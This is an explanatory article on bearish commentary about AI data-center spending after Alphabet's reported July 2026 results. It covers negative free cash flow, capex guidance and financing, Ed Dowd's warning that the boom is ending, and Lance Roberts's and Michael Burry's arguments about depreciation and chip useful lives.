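# Bearish commentary on AI capital spending after Alphabet's July 2026 guidance

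## Alphabet's July 2026 results and the fall in its shares

A small group of technology companies spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers for artificial intelligence. The largest spenders are Alphabet (Google's owner), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which analysts call hyperscalers. The money goes mainly on servers, chips, buildings and network equipment, and counts as capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on assets that last for years. Bearish commentators, who expect share prices to fall, argue that this spending exceeds what customers will pay for AI, or that the companies will run short of cash or credit before the returns arrive. The companies reply that they cannot build fast enough to serve the customers they already have.

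Alphabet published its results for the second quarter of 2026 after the stock market closed on 22 July. Sales grew quickly, but the company spent more on equipment and buildings than the cash its business generated after running costs, and it raised its spending plans again. Its shares fell 7.1% the next day.

### How free cash flow turned negative

Operating cash flow is the cash a business receives from customers, such as advertisers and cloud users, minus what it pays for wages, electricity, taxes and other running costs. Free cash flow is what remains after capex. In its earnings release, Alphabet (2026) reported operating cash flow of $39.069 billion and capex of $44.924 billion for April to June, so its free cash flow was −$5.855 billion. This was its first negative figure since it listed on the stock market, according to *史诗级抛售！Alphabet 现金流转负、特斯拉利润暴雷，科技七巨头单日市值狂泻近8000亿* (2026), an article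 on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

The same release allows a comparison with the four quarters before.

| Quarter | Operating cash flow ($bn) | Capex ($bn) | Free cash flow ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 27.7 | 22.4 | 5.3 |
| Q3 2025 | 48.4 | 24.0 | 24.5 |
| Q4 2025 | 52.4 | 27.9 | 24.6 |
| Q1 2026 | 45.8 | 35.7 | 10.1 |
| Q2 2026 | 39.1 | 44.9 | −5.9 |

Alphabet's capex doubled in a year, while its operating cash flow grew by 41%. The growth in cash flow looks larger because income taxes had reduced the 2025 quarter's figure by an unusual $9.6 billion. From the end of 2025, quarterly capex rose by $17 billion while quarterly operating cash flow fell by $13 billion.

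Some of that drop should reverse. Alphabet has begun selling systems built on its own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), for customers to install in their own data centers. It must build the systems before delivering them, and inventory absorbed $6.7 billion of cash in the quarter. Alphabet gets that cash back when customers pay for the systems, whereas it keeps the servers it builds for itself. Over the twelve months to June, free cash flow was still positive, at $53.3 billion.

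Alphabet's reported capital expenditure counts only the cash it has already paid. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it files with the US securities regulator, lists $29.1 billion of property and equipment that it had not yet paid for at the end of June, up from $10.6 billion a year earlier.

The income statement spreads the cost of the same purchases over their useful life, the number of years the company expects to use them. The yearly charge is called depreciation. A $60 million cluster of servers with a useful life of six years takes $60 million in cash when the bill is due, but reduces profit by only $10 million a year. The charge starts when the equipment is ready for use, which according to the filing can be months or years after purchase. Alphabet's depreciation for the quarter was $7.1 billion, less than a sixth of its capex. Operating income could therefore rise 30%, to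 $40.8 billion, in the same quarter that free cash flow turned negative. Lance Roberts, one of the two bearish writers whose articles followed, based his case on this gap.

### The spending forecast and the money raised to meet it

On the call with analysts that followed the release, Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, raised the company's guidance (its public forecast) for 2026 capex from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. She attributed the increase mainly to faster delivery of capacity, which would mean that part of it was spending brought forward. She repeated that capex would "increase significantly" in 2027 but gave no figure.

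Alphabet spent $80.6 billion on capex in the first half, so the new range leaves $114–124 billion for the second, more than the $91.4 billion it spent in all of 2025. That is roughly $57–62 billion a quarter. Its highest operating cash flow in any of the five quarters above was $52.4 billion, so free cash flow will stay negative unless Alphabet has a record quarter. Ashkenazi said free cash flow would remain "under pressure".

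Alphabet had already changed how it deals with its shareholders. In the first half of 2025 it spent $28.3 billion buying back its own shares. In the first half of 2026 it bought none, although its board's authorization still has $69.5 billion unused. In June it went the other way and sold stock, raising $49.6 billion after costs:

- $20.5 billion from a public offering of ordinary shares
- $10.0 billion from a private sale to an affiliate of Berkshire Hathaway, the investment conglomerate
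- $19.0 billion from preferred shares that must later convert into ordinary ones

It also sold notes, a form of bond, for another $20.3 billion in the same quarter, in euros, Canadian dollars and yen.

Together these sales brought in about twelve times the quarter's cash shortfall, so Alphabet was not struggling to pay its suppliers. It held $242.5 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June, but $80.0 billion of that was stock in SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which Alphabet could not yet freely sell. Its long-term debt had more than doubled in six months, from $46.5 billion to $98.2 billion. Despite its wealth, Alphabet had started to rely on outside investors, and whether they will keep funding it is a separate point of dispute.

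Much of Alphabet's committed future spending appears in neither its capex nor its debt. The company had signed leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centers, committing it to $85.2 billion of payments. These are off-balance-sheet obligations, which a company has committed to pay but does not yet record as debt. Alphabet's purchase commitments and other contractual obligations, mainly for technical infrastructure and inventory, came to $811.0 billion, about four times the year's planned capex. Of that, $200.7 billion was short-term.

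### Sales, backlog and a profit mostly on paper

Alphabet's revenue rose 24% from a year earlier to $119.8 billion, with Google Search up 17%. Google Cloud, which rents computing power and AI services to businesses, grew 82% to $24.8 billion. Alphabet (2026) had reported Cloud growth of 63% for the first quarter. The first TPU sales helped a little, but Ashkenazi told analysts that growth had accelerated meaningfully even without them. Cloud's operating income more than tripled to $8.8 billion, so Cloud was making money on Alphabet's capital spending, at least based on the depreciation charged so far.

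Cloud also had a backlog of $513.9 billion, about five years of revenue at the second quarter's rate. Backlog is contracted revenue that the company has not yet earned, and Alphabet excludes contracts that the customer can cancel. Alphabet expected to earn just over half of its total backlog within 24 months, an average of more than $32 billion a quarter, so existing contracts alone would raise Cloud's quarterly revenue well above its current level. The timing depends partly on whether Alphabet can build the capacity, and the revenue also depends on customers honoring their contracts.

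Alphabet's net income was $112.1 billion, or $9.11 a share, up from $2.31 a share a year earlier. Nearly all of the increase came from gains in the value of shares it owns in other companies. Accounting rules require Alphabet to raise the recorded value of such a stake when the market price goes up or, for a private company, when someone buys similar shares at a higher price. The rise counts as income even if Alphabet sells nothing. Alphabet said these gains added $77.1 billion after tax, or $6.26 a share. Subtracting them leaves earnings of $2.85 a share, 23% more than a year earlier, which is close to the growth in revenue.

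News reports differed on the source of the gains. The headline of an Associated Press story, *Alphabet's SpaceX stake fuels a $98 billion gain, beating estimates* (Ortutay, 2026), credited only SpaceX. The 10-Q names SpaceX and "a private company", and its breakdown suggests that the private company contributed more, since $77.4 billion of the pre-tax gain came from holdings with no public market price and $21.4 billion from marketable and other shares. The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* identified the private company as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Alphabet owned roughly 14% of Anthropic, whose valuation had tripled during the quarter, for a gain of around $80 billion. The gains were not cash, so the cash flow statement subtracts them, which is why a quarter with $112 billion of profit produced only $39 billion in cash from operations.

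### The market on 23 July

Alphabet's shares fell after the results as investors focused on its spending plans, which S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) called "increasingly aggressive". The shares closed down 7.1% on Thursday 23 July, their worst day since May 2025, 金融界 reported. Tesla also published its results on the evening of 22 July, and its shares fell 15%.

All of the Magnificent Seven stocks (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) closed lower, and an index of the group lost 4.8%, its biggest one-day fall since the tariff scare of April 2025. The group lost $797 billion in value according to 金融界, or $787 billion according to Revell's *Magnificent 7 stocks shed hundreds of billions amid AI spending fears* (2026). The wider market fell less, with the S&P 500 index of large American companies losing 1.2% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite 2.15%.

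There was other bad news that day besides AI spending. Tesla's revenue beat forecasts, but its profit margin and earnings per share fell well short, and Musk told investors to expect a year of heavy capital spending there too. 闫 (2026), in *US stocks plunge as Alphabet, Tesla shares tumble, oil prices rise*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that oil rose above $100 a barrel amid fighting in the Middle East. Revell also cited uncertainty over the Iran war. Venema (2026), in *Dow Dives 506 Points as Alphabet Stock Sinks*, added rising bond yields, which make borrowing more expensive and profits in the distant future worth less today.

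Nobody can divide the fall exactly among these causes, but the differences between sectors give some guidance. Communication services, which includes Alphabet, lost 5.2%, and consumer discretionary, which includes Tesla, lost 5.1%. Industrial companies gained 1.8% and health companies 1.3%. High oil prices and higher yields ought to have hurt many industrial companies as well. They may account for some of the weakness in the broad indexes, but they poorly explain losses so concentrated in the companies that had just reported and their closest peers. Tesla's missed earnings are a bigger complication, because they gave investors a reason to sell that had little to do with AI data centers.

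The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index slipped only 0.5% on 23 July and was still up more than 70% for the year. Jonathan Krinsky, an analyst at the brokerage BTIG, noted that chipmakers have rarely held up on days when the Magnificent Seven lost more than 3%. If investors had decided that the building boom was about to stop, chipmakers' shares should have been among the first to fall. Investors instead marked down the companies paying for the boom, while Apple, which has kept its capex low, was a relative haven. Jason Lemire, chief investment officer of Bold Wealth Partners, similarly argued that the risk in technology leaders once prized for steady cash had fundamentally changed. That view is bearish on Alphabet but compatible with years more of heavy spending.

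The two articles at the center of the later debate appeared within days:

- **22 July 2026:** Alphabet publishes its second-quarter results and raises its capex guidance.
- **23 July 2026:** Alphabet's shares fall 7.1%, and the Magnificent Seven lose roughly $800 billion in value.
- **Late July 2026:** ZeroHedge, a financial website known for bearish commentary, republishes a warning by the investor Ed Dowd, from his Substack newsletter, that the AI spending boom is ending.
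- **Late July 2026:** ZeroHedge republishes "The AI Capex Bill Comes Due" by the portfolio manager Lance Roberts, from his site RealInvestmentAdvice.

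## Ed Dowd's warning that the spending boom was ending

Dowd's warning circulated in the same days as Alphabet's results but was almost certainly not a response to them. He published it on his Substack newsletter, Beyond the Narrative, as *Wall Street's AI Capex Party…It's 2 AM & The Bar Is About to Close!*, and ZeroHedge republished it under a new headline before the end of July. The essay cites an article of 19 July, so it dates from the second half of the month, but it never mentions Alphabet. On 22 July, the day Alphabet reported after the market closed, Szafron (2026), in *The credit cycle has turned and it eventually reaches your pension*, described an interview for the precious-metals site Kitco News in which Dowd gave the same four reasons for expecting the boom to pause.

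### Dowd's career and forecasting record

Dowd sold bonds to institutions at HSBC in the 1990s, researched electric utilities at the investment bank Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, and covered technology shares at Independence Investment from 1999 to 2002, according to Zonebourse's *Edward P. Dowd*. He was in that last job during the dot-com crash, which he usually compares to AI. He moved to the asset manager BlackRock in 2005. A 2010 BlackRock filing lists him as a managing director who ran two growth-stock funds with Jeffrey Lindsey. The standard version of his biography, as in Grabien's *Edward Dowd*, describes him as managing a $14 billion portfolio for ten years and does not mention Lindsey.

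His record there was respectable. In the five years to the end of 2009, institutional shares in the fund the pair had run longest returned 2.89% a year, compared with 1.63% for an index of large growth companies, though part of the fund's return came from a legal settlement.

Dowd later co-founded Phinance Technologies, which sells economic reports and consulting. He and the firm blamed COVID-19 vaccines for about 300,000 American deaths. In *No Evidence Excess Deaths Linked to Vaccines, Contrary to Claims Online* (2023), FactCheck.org found no evidence for this claim. Phinance had used all excess deaths among working-age adults in 2021 and 2022 as its estimate of vaccine deaths, although COVID-19 killed nearly 200,000 people under 65 in those years. The vaccine claim has no bearing on whether lenders are retreating from AI, but it is a reason to check Dowd's figures before relying on them.

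Dowd has forecast a recession, a financial crisis or a serious slowdown for every year from 2023 to 2026. In August 2024 he told Michelle Makori of Kitco News that financial turmoil would spread over the next 24 months and that the United States would end up with six to eight major banks (Golubova, *The countdown is on*, 2024). In May 2025 he predicted a recession, a bursting AI bubble and a possible 50% fall in stocks (The Daily Hodl, *Market Meltdown and Recession Incoming, Warns Former BlackRock Fund Manager Edward Dowd*, 2025). That October, Taggart reported in *Ed Dowd* (2025) that he expected a "ginormous" correction now that a "sugar high", partly from AI capex, had passed.

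Dowd made the forecast closest to the July essay in a 2025 interview. The investment channel Wealthion summarized the interview by stating that AI spending had peaked and the AI boom was over. Dowd was far off about the peak. Hyperscalers spent about $380 billion on capex that year and expected to spend roughly double in 2026, according to Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels*.

He admits some of this. Palisade Radio's *Edward Dowd* (2025) summarizes his explanation for why the recessions he expected in late 2023 and early 2024 did not arrive: he had not allowed for mass illegal immigration, which he believes propped up spending and rents. He also told Szafron that he had been early on stocks, since the S&P 500 rose another 17% after he began warning in 2025. His January 2025 forecast that the housing market would weaken looks better. Szafron found that independent data broadly supported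 his picture of a stalled market, with 10.3 months' supply of new homes for sale in May 2026.

Dowd holds cash, gold and long-dated US government bonds and owns no stocks, so he stands to gain if he is right. He is "positive on AI as a technology" and compares it to the railroads and the internet, which in his view were useful for society in the long run but painful for many of the people who financed them.

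### Four causes and how each would reduce spending

The essay discusses private credit first. Private credit funds lend companies money from pension funds, insurers and wealthy individuals. In a companion essay, *Private Credit*, Dowd traces the funds' growth to rules that discouraged banks from making risky loans after the 2008 financial crisis. The money reaches AI partly through data center developers. Chicago Booth explains that a hyperscaler may lease a data center from a developer that borrowed from these funds to build and equip it.

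Dowd cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that private credit could supply up to half of the outside financing for the data-center buildout. He says investors are now pulling their money out and some funds have restricted withdrawals. A fund that is losing cash has little to lend, so developers must either pay more to borrow or postpone projects, and they don't order chips for the projects they postpone. Dowd adds that easy credit pushed up the price of chips and construction, so each new data center must now earn more to repay its lenders.

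Dowd cares most about this cause because "credit markets always end the party". He offers little explanation beyond saying that lenders question profitability first, but the reasoning is sensible. A lender receives only the agreed interest however well the borrower does, and can lose the whole loan if the borrower fails. A shareholder with a chance of a tenfold gain can accept doubts that would stop a lender. Dowd's historical example, which he gave to Szafron, is the dot-com bubble, but one example is weak support for "always".

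His second cause is weakening business demand. He argues that companies rushed to give their staff AI tools and are now restricting them because the bills exceeded their budgets. AI developers charge businesses by the token, the unit of text that their models read and write. If customers buy fewer tokens, the developers rent fewer servers from the hyperscalers, which then order fewer chips. Dowd cites Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, who complains that businesses are paying for tokens that create no reliable value.

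Dowd also treats pricing by the token as an admission that AI models don't produce lasting gains. If they did, he reasons, their developers would charge according to the value created or take a stake in the customer's business. This inference is weak, because power companies also charge by the unit and electricity is still useful.

The third cause is competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often at lower cost. Dowd names DeepSeek and Kimi K3, both from Chinese companies, and says that Kimi K3 rivals the best models of OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the price. The two American companies have to cut their prices or lose customers. Slower revenue growth makes it harder for them to sell shares to the public and more expensive to borrow. They can then pay for less computing capacity, which eventually reduces sales for chipmakers and other suppliers.

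Electricity is the fourth. New power plants and transmission lines take years to permit and build, and residents near proposed data centers are objecting to higher bills, water use and the loss of land. Dowd expects a political compromise between building new supply and taking power from other users, if necessary through rolling blackouts. Either way, data centers would open later and cost more, even if money were unlimited.

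Dowd also estimates in the essay that companies involved in AI, directly or indirectly, make up about 45% of the value of the S&P 500, and that semiconductor companies alone make up 19–20%. Because of this concentration, a slowdown in capex would hurt anyone who owns an ordinary index fund, though the concentration would not itself cause a slowdown.

### The second derivative

Dowd writes that "the second derivative is turning". He is referring to whether growth in spending is speeding up or slowing down, not to the level of spending. In mathematics, the second derivative measures how fast a quantity's rate of change is changing. A car that goes from 50 to 60 miles an hour in one minute and from 60 to 63 in the next is still speeding up, but by less.

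The table starts from the hyperscaler totals above and shows two possibilities for 2027. The lower figure is invented for illustration. The higher one is a forecast by Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya that appears in Morningstar's *It's the worst time in years to invest in AI credit markets*.

| Year | Capex ($bn) | Increase on previous year ($bn) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 380 | – | – |
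| 2026 | 760 | 380 | 100% |
| 2027, illustration | 1,000 | 240 | 32% |
| 2027, Bank of America forecast | 1,200 | 440 | 58% |

In the illustration, spending reaches a record in 2027 and no projects are canceled, but spending rises by less than it did in 2026. A chipmaker whose sales follow capex would go from doubling its revenue to growing by a third. If its share price assumed another doubling, the shares would probably fall even though the company was having its best year ever. In an interview from about May 2026, which Buyside Digest transcribed, Dowd said that analysts simply extend past growth into their forecasts, and that one company reporting a little weakness would be enough for "the whole thing" to implode.

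In the Bank of America forecast, percentage growth falls from 100% to 58%, but the dollar increase rises from $380 billion to $440 billion, so the second derivative, strictly defined, is still positive. Percentage growth nearly always slows as a total gets larger, so this kind of slowdown is poor evidence that a boom is about to end.

Alphabet's own spending was still rising in July. Its quarterly capex rose by $1.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025, then by $3.9 billion, $7.8 billion and $9.2 billion in the next three quarters. Percentage growth had at most leveled off, at 28% and then 26% in the last two quarters, and the new guidance implied further large increases. Dowd may have been right about lenders or customers at that point, but his favorite indicator contradicted his warning at Alphabet, whose results had just alarmed investors.

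Dowd also uses "second derivative" loosely. He applies it both to slower growth in spending and to companies cutting their AI budgets, which is a stronger claim because it means they are spending less. This lets him move from "growth is slowing", which is likely sooner or later, to "the bar is about to close", which is a much bigger claim.

### Whether the four causes support the conclusion

A lasting fall in demand would end the boom by itself. If the businesses that ultimately use AI will not pay for it, more data centers are not worth building, even if credit and electricity are available. The boom would take time to end, because customers have signed contracts years ahead (Alphabet's cloud backlog alone was $513.9 billion) and hyperscalers have made purchase commitments of their own.

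A retreat by private credit would not be enough to end the spending boom. Suppose hyperscalers and developers pay for $60 of every $100 of construction from their own cash and raise $40 from outside. If private credit provided half of the outside money, its complete withdrawal would remove $20, and only if banks, bond buyers and shareholders replaced none of it. Alphabet raised about $70 billion from stock and bond investors in the second quarter without using private credit funds. Dowd's credit argument therefore holds only if other lenders lose confidence too. It is stronger for developers and smaller cloud companies, which lack a profitable business to draw on. It is also stronger for growth in spending than for the level of spending. Chicago Booth expects hyperscaler capex to overtake operating cash flow, after which any further increase would require outside money.

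The argument that cheap open-weight models will reduce capital spending depends on the argument about demand. These models reduce the revenue from each token, but they run on chips in data centers like any other model. If the price of a token fell by 80% and customers then used five times as many, they would spend the same amount and the industry would have five times as many tokens to process. Capital spending falls only if usage grows little in response to lower prices, or if the new models need so much less computing that existing machines can handle the extra usage. When Szafron pointed out that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, was itself seeking investment at a $50 billion valuation, Dowd replied that commodity-like pricing would still leave much of the investment stranded. The money invested in OpenAI and Anthropic could well be stranded while the companies that own the servers stay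 busy.

A power shortage could hold down spending on its own, since a server without electricity earns nothing. But it would delay projects more than cancel them, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim about demand. Electricity limits construction only if companies want to run more servers than the grid can supply, so the shortage would ease if customers were cutting back. While it lasts, the shortage protects companies that already have connected data centers, because scarce capacity sells at high prices and competitors cannot add much more. It also prevents overbuilding, which should give some reassurance to investors worried about that risk.

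The two claims can both be true at different times. Dowd came close to explaining how in the Buyside Digest interview, though he was talking about chips. A purchasing manager who needs a million units, and hears that the supplier can deliver only half of any order, orders two million in the hope of receiving one million. Other buyers do the same, so the supplier receives orders for twice the real demand. When supply improves or the economy weakens, the buyers cancel, and the supplier is left with the inventory. On this account, the shortage helps cause a later glut. This argument is better than anything on the subject in Dowd's July essay, which doesn't include it.

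The causes Dowd lists also overlap. Lenders worry about AI partly because they doubt that customers will pay, and cheap competitors are one reason for that doubt. If so, tighter credit is largely a result of those other problems, and counting it separately exaggerates the case. Private credit funds can also run short of cash because of bad loans to companies unrelated to AI. If they then lent less, data centers would face an independent problem, but it would be weak evidence about whether AI is profitable.

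### Dates, signs and later versions

Dowd's July essay makes almost no predictions that could be checked on a particular date. The closest is that the OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs will probably slip into 2027, if they happen at all. He also thinks private credit is less likely to fund data centers in the near term. He expects an "eventual" slowdown in capex but does not say when, writing only that "the party isn't over tomorrow" and that a fall tends to be swift once the last willing buyer or lender steps away. He does not estimate how far spending or share prices would drop.

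Dowd had been more specific in the spring, when he said in the Buyside Digest interview that he expected the stock market to fall 20–30% within three to six months, followed by a failed recovery and new lows. The six-month period ended around November 2026.

In place of dates, the July essay ends with things to watch:

- money moving into and out of private credit funds
- construction of new power supply
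- pressure on prices from models like Kimi
- whether growth is speeding up or slowing down in "money, megawatts, and model costs"

These are reasonable things to follow, but Dowd sets no threshold for any of them. It is also hard to tell which results would count against his forecast. More power construction, for instance, would relieve one of his constraints but add to the overbuilding he fears.

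In August ZeroHedge carried an item in which Dowd warned of a possible correction of 40–50%, a figure that had not appeared in the essay. It was about twice the first fall he had predicted in May, but he had given similar figures before. He used the same range with Szafron in July, arguing that a drop of that size would justify having sat out the gains, and in May 2025 his figure was 50%.

In the essay that ZeroHedge carried in October, Dowd shifted his emphasis and presented bubbles as a normal feature of capitalism. He was answering Chris Wood, head of equity strategy at the investment bank Jefferies, who expected "massive capital destruction". FT Alphaville's *This is nuts. When's the crash?* summarizes Wood's reasons as customers economizing on tokens and Chinese open-source models diverting their spending, which are two of Dowd's own four causes. Dowd's view of bubbles fits his old comparison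 with the railroads, where investors lost fortunes but the track stayed in use, and it is compatible with his forecast of a crash. It is also much harder to disprove than his July claim, because it doesn't depend on when the bubble bursts.

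## Lance Roberts's depreciation argument, republished by ZeroHedge

Lance Roberts argued that the hyperscalers had not yet deducted most of the cost of their new data centers from their profits. His article, *The AI Capex Bill Comes Due*, appeared on his firm's website, Real Investment Advice, the weekend after Alphabet's results. ZeroHedge republished it within days.

ZeroHedge publishes outside articles like this one alongside its own posts, which it signs with the pseudonym Tyler Durden. In its own report on Alphabet on 22 July, ZeroHedge called the spending "stupid" and the chips overpriced. Roberts was much milder. He saw nothing improper in the companies' accounting and ranked their managers among the best capital allocators of the past two decades.

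Roberts is chief investment officer of RIA Advisors, which manages clients' money. In July the firm held AI stocks at "target weight", the share of the portfolio its own model prescribes, and was waiting for more companies to report results before buying more. Dowd, by contrast, owned no stocks.

Roberts had worried for some time about the market's dependence on AI. In May he told the interviewer Adam Taggart that forecast earnings growth for the S&P 500 would fall to zero without AI infrastructure and energy companies (Phillips, 2026, *S&P 500 Other Than AI Infrastructure Is Growing at 0%*). His July articles give a reason to doubt those companies' earnings growth.

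### Profits now, costs later

Roberts had explained the accounting on 24 July in a companion piece, *AI Capex Depreciation Risk Is The Catch To Record Earnings*, which thenote.app summarizes. When Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, delivers an order, it books the full sale and profit at once. The buyer spreads the cost over the equipment's useful life, and starts later if the data center is unfinished.

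Suppose a chipmaker spends $20 billion making servers and sells them to a hyperscaler for $60 billion. The chipmaker reports a profit of $40 billion. The hyperscaler spreads its cost over the servers' useful life of six years, so it reports an expense of $10 billion in the first year. The two companies' combined profits have risen by $30 billion before anyone has paid for any AI. Over the next five years, the hyperscaler expenses the other $50 billion. The two companies then have a combined loss of $20 billion, which is what the servers cost to make, and they need revenue from AI customers to turn that loss into a gain.

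An S&P 500 index fund owns both companies, so its earnings look better in the first year than they will later unless that revenue arrives. Todd Castagno, an accounting analyst at Morgan Stanley, called this period "a golden window where everybody looks good", and Roberts borrowed the phrase.

The window stays open as long as purchases grow quickly, because each year's new sales then outweigh the charges left over from earlier years. It starts to close when growth slows. Roberts's argument makes Dowd's more serious, because a slowdown in capex would cut the chipmakers' profits immediately while the hyperscalers' depreciation kept rising for years.

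### What the $211 billion includes

Roberts put the five hyperscalers' 2026 capex at more than $725 billion, up from about $412 billion in 2025, and their 2026 depreciation at $211 billion. He concluded from the difference that more than half a trillion dollars of the year's spending would reach the income statement in later years.

The 2025 total and the depreciation figure also appear in *AI狂潮推高美股盈利，但华尔街警告：巨额折旧成本还没入账*, the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article. The summary gives a somewhat higher forecast for 2026 capex, about $760 billion, and describes the $211 billion as all of the five companies' depreciation and amortization. (Amortization is the equivalent charge for intangible assets such as patents.) The $211 billion therefore includes charges on servers and buildings bought in earlier years, so Roberts's subtraction doesn't measure what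 he said it did.

For example, a company starts with no servers, buys $60 billion of them every year, and takes a full year's depreciation in the year of purchase. The table shows its annual depreciation charge if it assumes that servers last six years and if it assumes three.

| Year | Cash spent ($bn) | Charge, six-year life ($bn) | Charge, three-year life ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 10 | 20 |
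| 2 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| 4 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 5 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| 6 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

In year 3, on the six-year schedule, the company spends $60 billion and records $30 billion in depreciation. By Roberts's method, $30 billion of that year's purchases would remain to be expensed. The right figure is $50 billion, because only $10 billion of the depreciation is for year 3's servers and the other $20 billion is for servers from years 1 and 2.

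The same correction raises the deferred cost in Roberts's real numbers. If the hyperscalers spent the whole $725 billion on servers with six-year lives, spread evenly over 2026, they would expense only about $60 billion that year, because the average server would have been in use for six months. About $665 billion would be left to expense in later years. The true remainder is probably higher, because buildings last much longer than six years and much of the equipment is not yet running. Roberts's figure is roughly the amount by which the recorded value of the companies' assets will grow in 2026. Because he understated the deferred cost, his mistake doesn't weaken his argument.

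In the table, the company spends the same cash on either schedule, but the longer one adds $90 billion to its reported pre-tax profit over the first five years. From year 6 onward, profits are the same on both. A longer useful life therefore raises a company's reported profit only while its fleet is growing. Hyperscaler capex has been growing very fast, so the choice matters a great deal for these companies.

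### Burry's $176 billion

Roberts conceded that "a GPU is not a railroad", referring to the graphics processing units that do most AI work. He wrote that if the chips wear out or go out of date sooner than the companies assume, depreciation comes faster and the companies have less time to earn their money back. He left the question of how long the chips will stay useful to be settled company by company.

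In posts of 11 November 2025, which Parker discusses in *The Useful Life Question*, Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crisis, had already estimated that the hyperscalers would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He calculated that by 2028 Oracle would be overstating its earnings by 26.9% and Meta by 20.8%. According to Friedman (2026), in *The $176 Billion Accounting Question at the Heart of the AI Boom*, Burry's premise is that Nvidia's chips have an economic life of two or three years, while the companies depreciate them over five or six.

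Spread evenly, $176 billion is about $59 billion a year. The Wallstreetcn summary puts the five companies' expected net income for 2026 at $506 billion, so Burry's adjustment would remove about a tenth of it after tax. That would be a serious overstatement of profits, but the group would still be well in profit. The bank Barclays separately reached a similar figure, estimating that higher depreciation would take 5–10% off earnings per share at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta (quoted in DSHR's Blog, 2025). Burry made his estimate before the companies raised their spending plans for 2026, so if he is right about how long chips last, $176 billion is now probably too low.

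Burry went further and called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". That charge is hard to defend. An article in the National Law Review explains that American accounting rules treat a new useful life as a change of estimate, not as fraud or the correction of an error. The companies also publish the useful lives they use, and have often published the effect on profit when they changed them, which allows Burry and others to dispute the estimates. His case requires only that the estimates are too optimistic, which is possible even if they are lawful and public.

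### The lives the companies use

*GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) collects the useful lives from the companies' latest annual reports. None of the companies lists GPUs separately, so investors see one figure, or a range, that covers both AI chips and ordinary servers. Oracle's figure below comes from DSHR's Blog.

| Company | Stated life of servers | Changes since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None stated in the latest report |
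| Amazon | Six years, five for some | Four to five in 2022, five to six in 2024, some back to five in 2025 |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Most servers to 5.5 in 2025 |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | Four to six in 2022 |
| Oracle | Six years | Four to five in 2023, five to six in 2024 |

Small changes to the assumed useful life of servers can add billions of dollars to reported profit. Amazon's extension from five years to six in 2024 cut that year's depreciation by $3.2 billion and added $2.5 billion to net income, according to the filing quoted in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Meta's extension to 5.5 years added $2.59 billion to its net income in 2025, or $1.00 a share.

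On 1 January 2025, Amazon shortened the useful life it assumed for some equipment, while Meta lengthened its own estimate. Amazon's change reduced its net income that year by $1.0 billion. In a filing quoted by Behind the Balance Sheet, the company attributed the change to the faster pace of technology, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning". It also retired some equipment early. Skeptics like this example because companies rarely choose to report lower profits, and Amazon runs one of the largest server fleets in the world. But Amazon came down from six years and Meta went up from four or five, so their estimates ended close together and well above Burry's two or three years.

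The history also weakens the suspicion that the companies lengthened their servers' useful lives to hide the cost of AI. Microsoft raised its estimate from four years to six in 2022, according to The Star's *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year* (2025), and Amazon raised its estimate from four to five in January of that year. Both changes came before the AI spending boom and were based on ordinary servers. It is less clear that the same estimates suit AI chips, which Nvidia replaces with a new generation every 12 to 18 months.

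Two companies lengthened the useful lives of some assets again in 2026. Meta moved some of its non-AI servers to seven years, according to CTech's *The AI spending surge has a catch*. On 29 July, about four days after Roberts's article, Microsoft said it was extending the lives of its data centers, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026). Sean found no change to server lives in Microsoft's next annual report, so the extension apparently covered buildings or other long-lived assets. Both changes raise reported profit, and neither seems to affect the AI chips Burry wrote about. They suggest that the companies feel pressure from depreciation and are looking for places to reduce it.

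### How long chips earn money

A five-year-old chip can still run. Fortune (2025) quoted an investor named Morrow, who compared old chips to an old laptop that struggles with new software and that few people would pay much to use. Morrow owned no technology stocks and stood to gain if they fell. One analyst in the same article put the chips' true life at only one to two years.

Rental prices are better evidence, since they show what customers pay for old chips when they have a choice. The fund manager Nucleus Wealth found that Nvidia's H100, then three years old, rented for about $2 an hour, down from about $3 in early 2025, against an estimated ownership cost of $1 an hour. The A100, then five years old, cost an estimated $0.50–0.70 an hour to own and still rented at a profit. These costs are one manager's rough estimates, but a five-year-old chip that still rents at a profit is evidence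 against the claim that chips are useful for only two years.

By November 2026 the rental market had moved further against Burry. Carmen Li, who runs the price-tracking company Silicon Data, said rents for certain older chips were rising even as new generations arrived, according to *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026). Nvidia's finance chief had said in August that its chips were fully used in every cloud it supplies and that supply would remain short until at least the end of its 2028 fiscal year. Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so, but it was also still shipping chips from two generations back, which suggests that customers still wanted them.

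Duprey points out that high rents do not settle the accounting question, and there are two good reasons to agree. First, rents during a shortage are a poor guide to rents after it, because customers who cannot get new chips will pay well for old ones, and Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, could ease the shortage. Second, the chips bought in 2026, at the height of the boom, will be four or five years old in 2030 or 2031, and nobody knows how scarce computing will be then.

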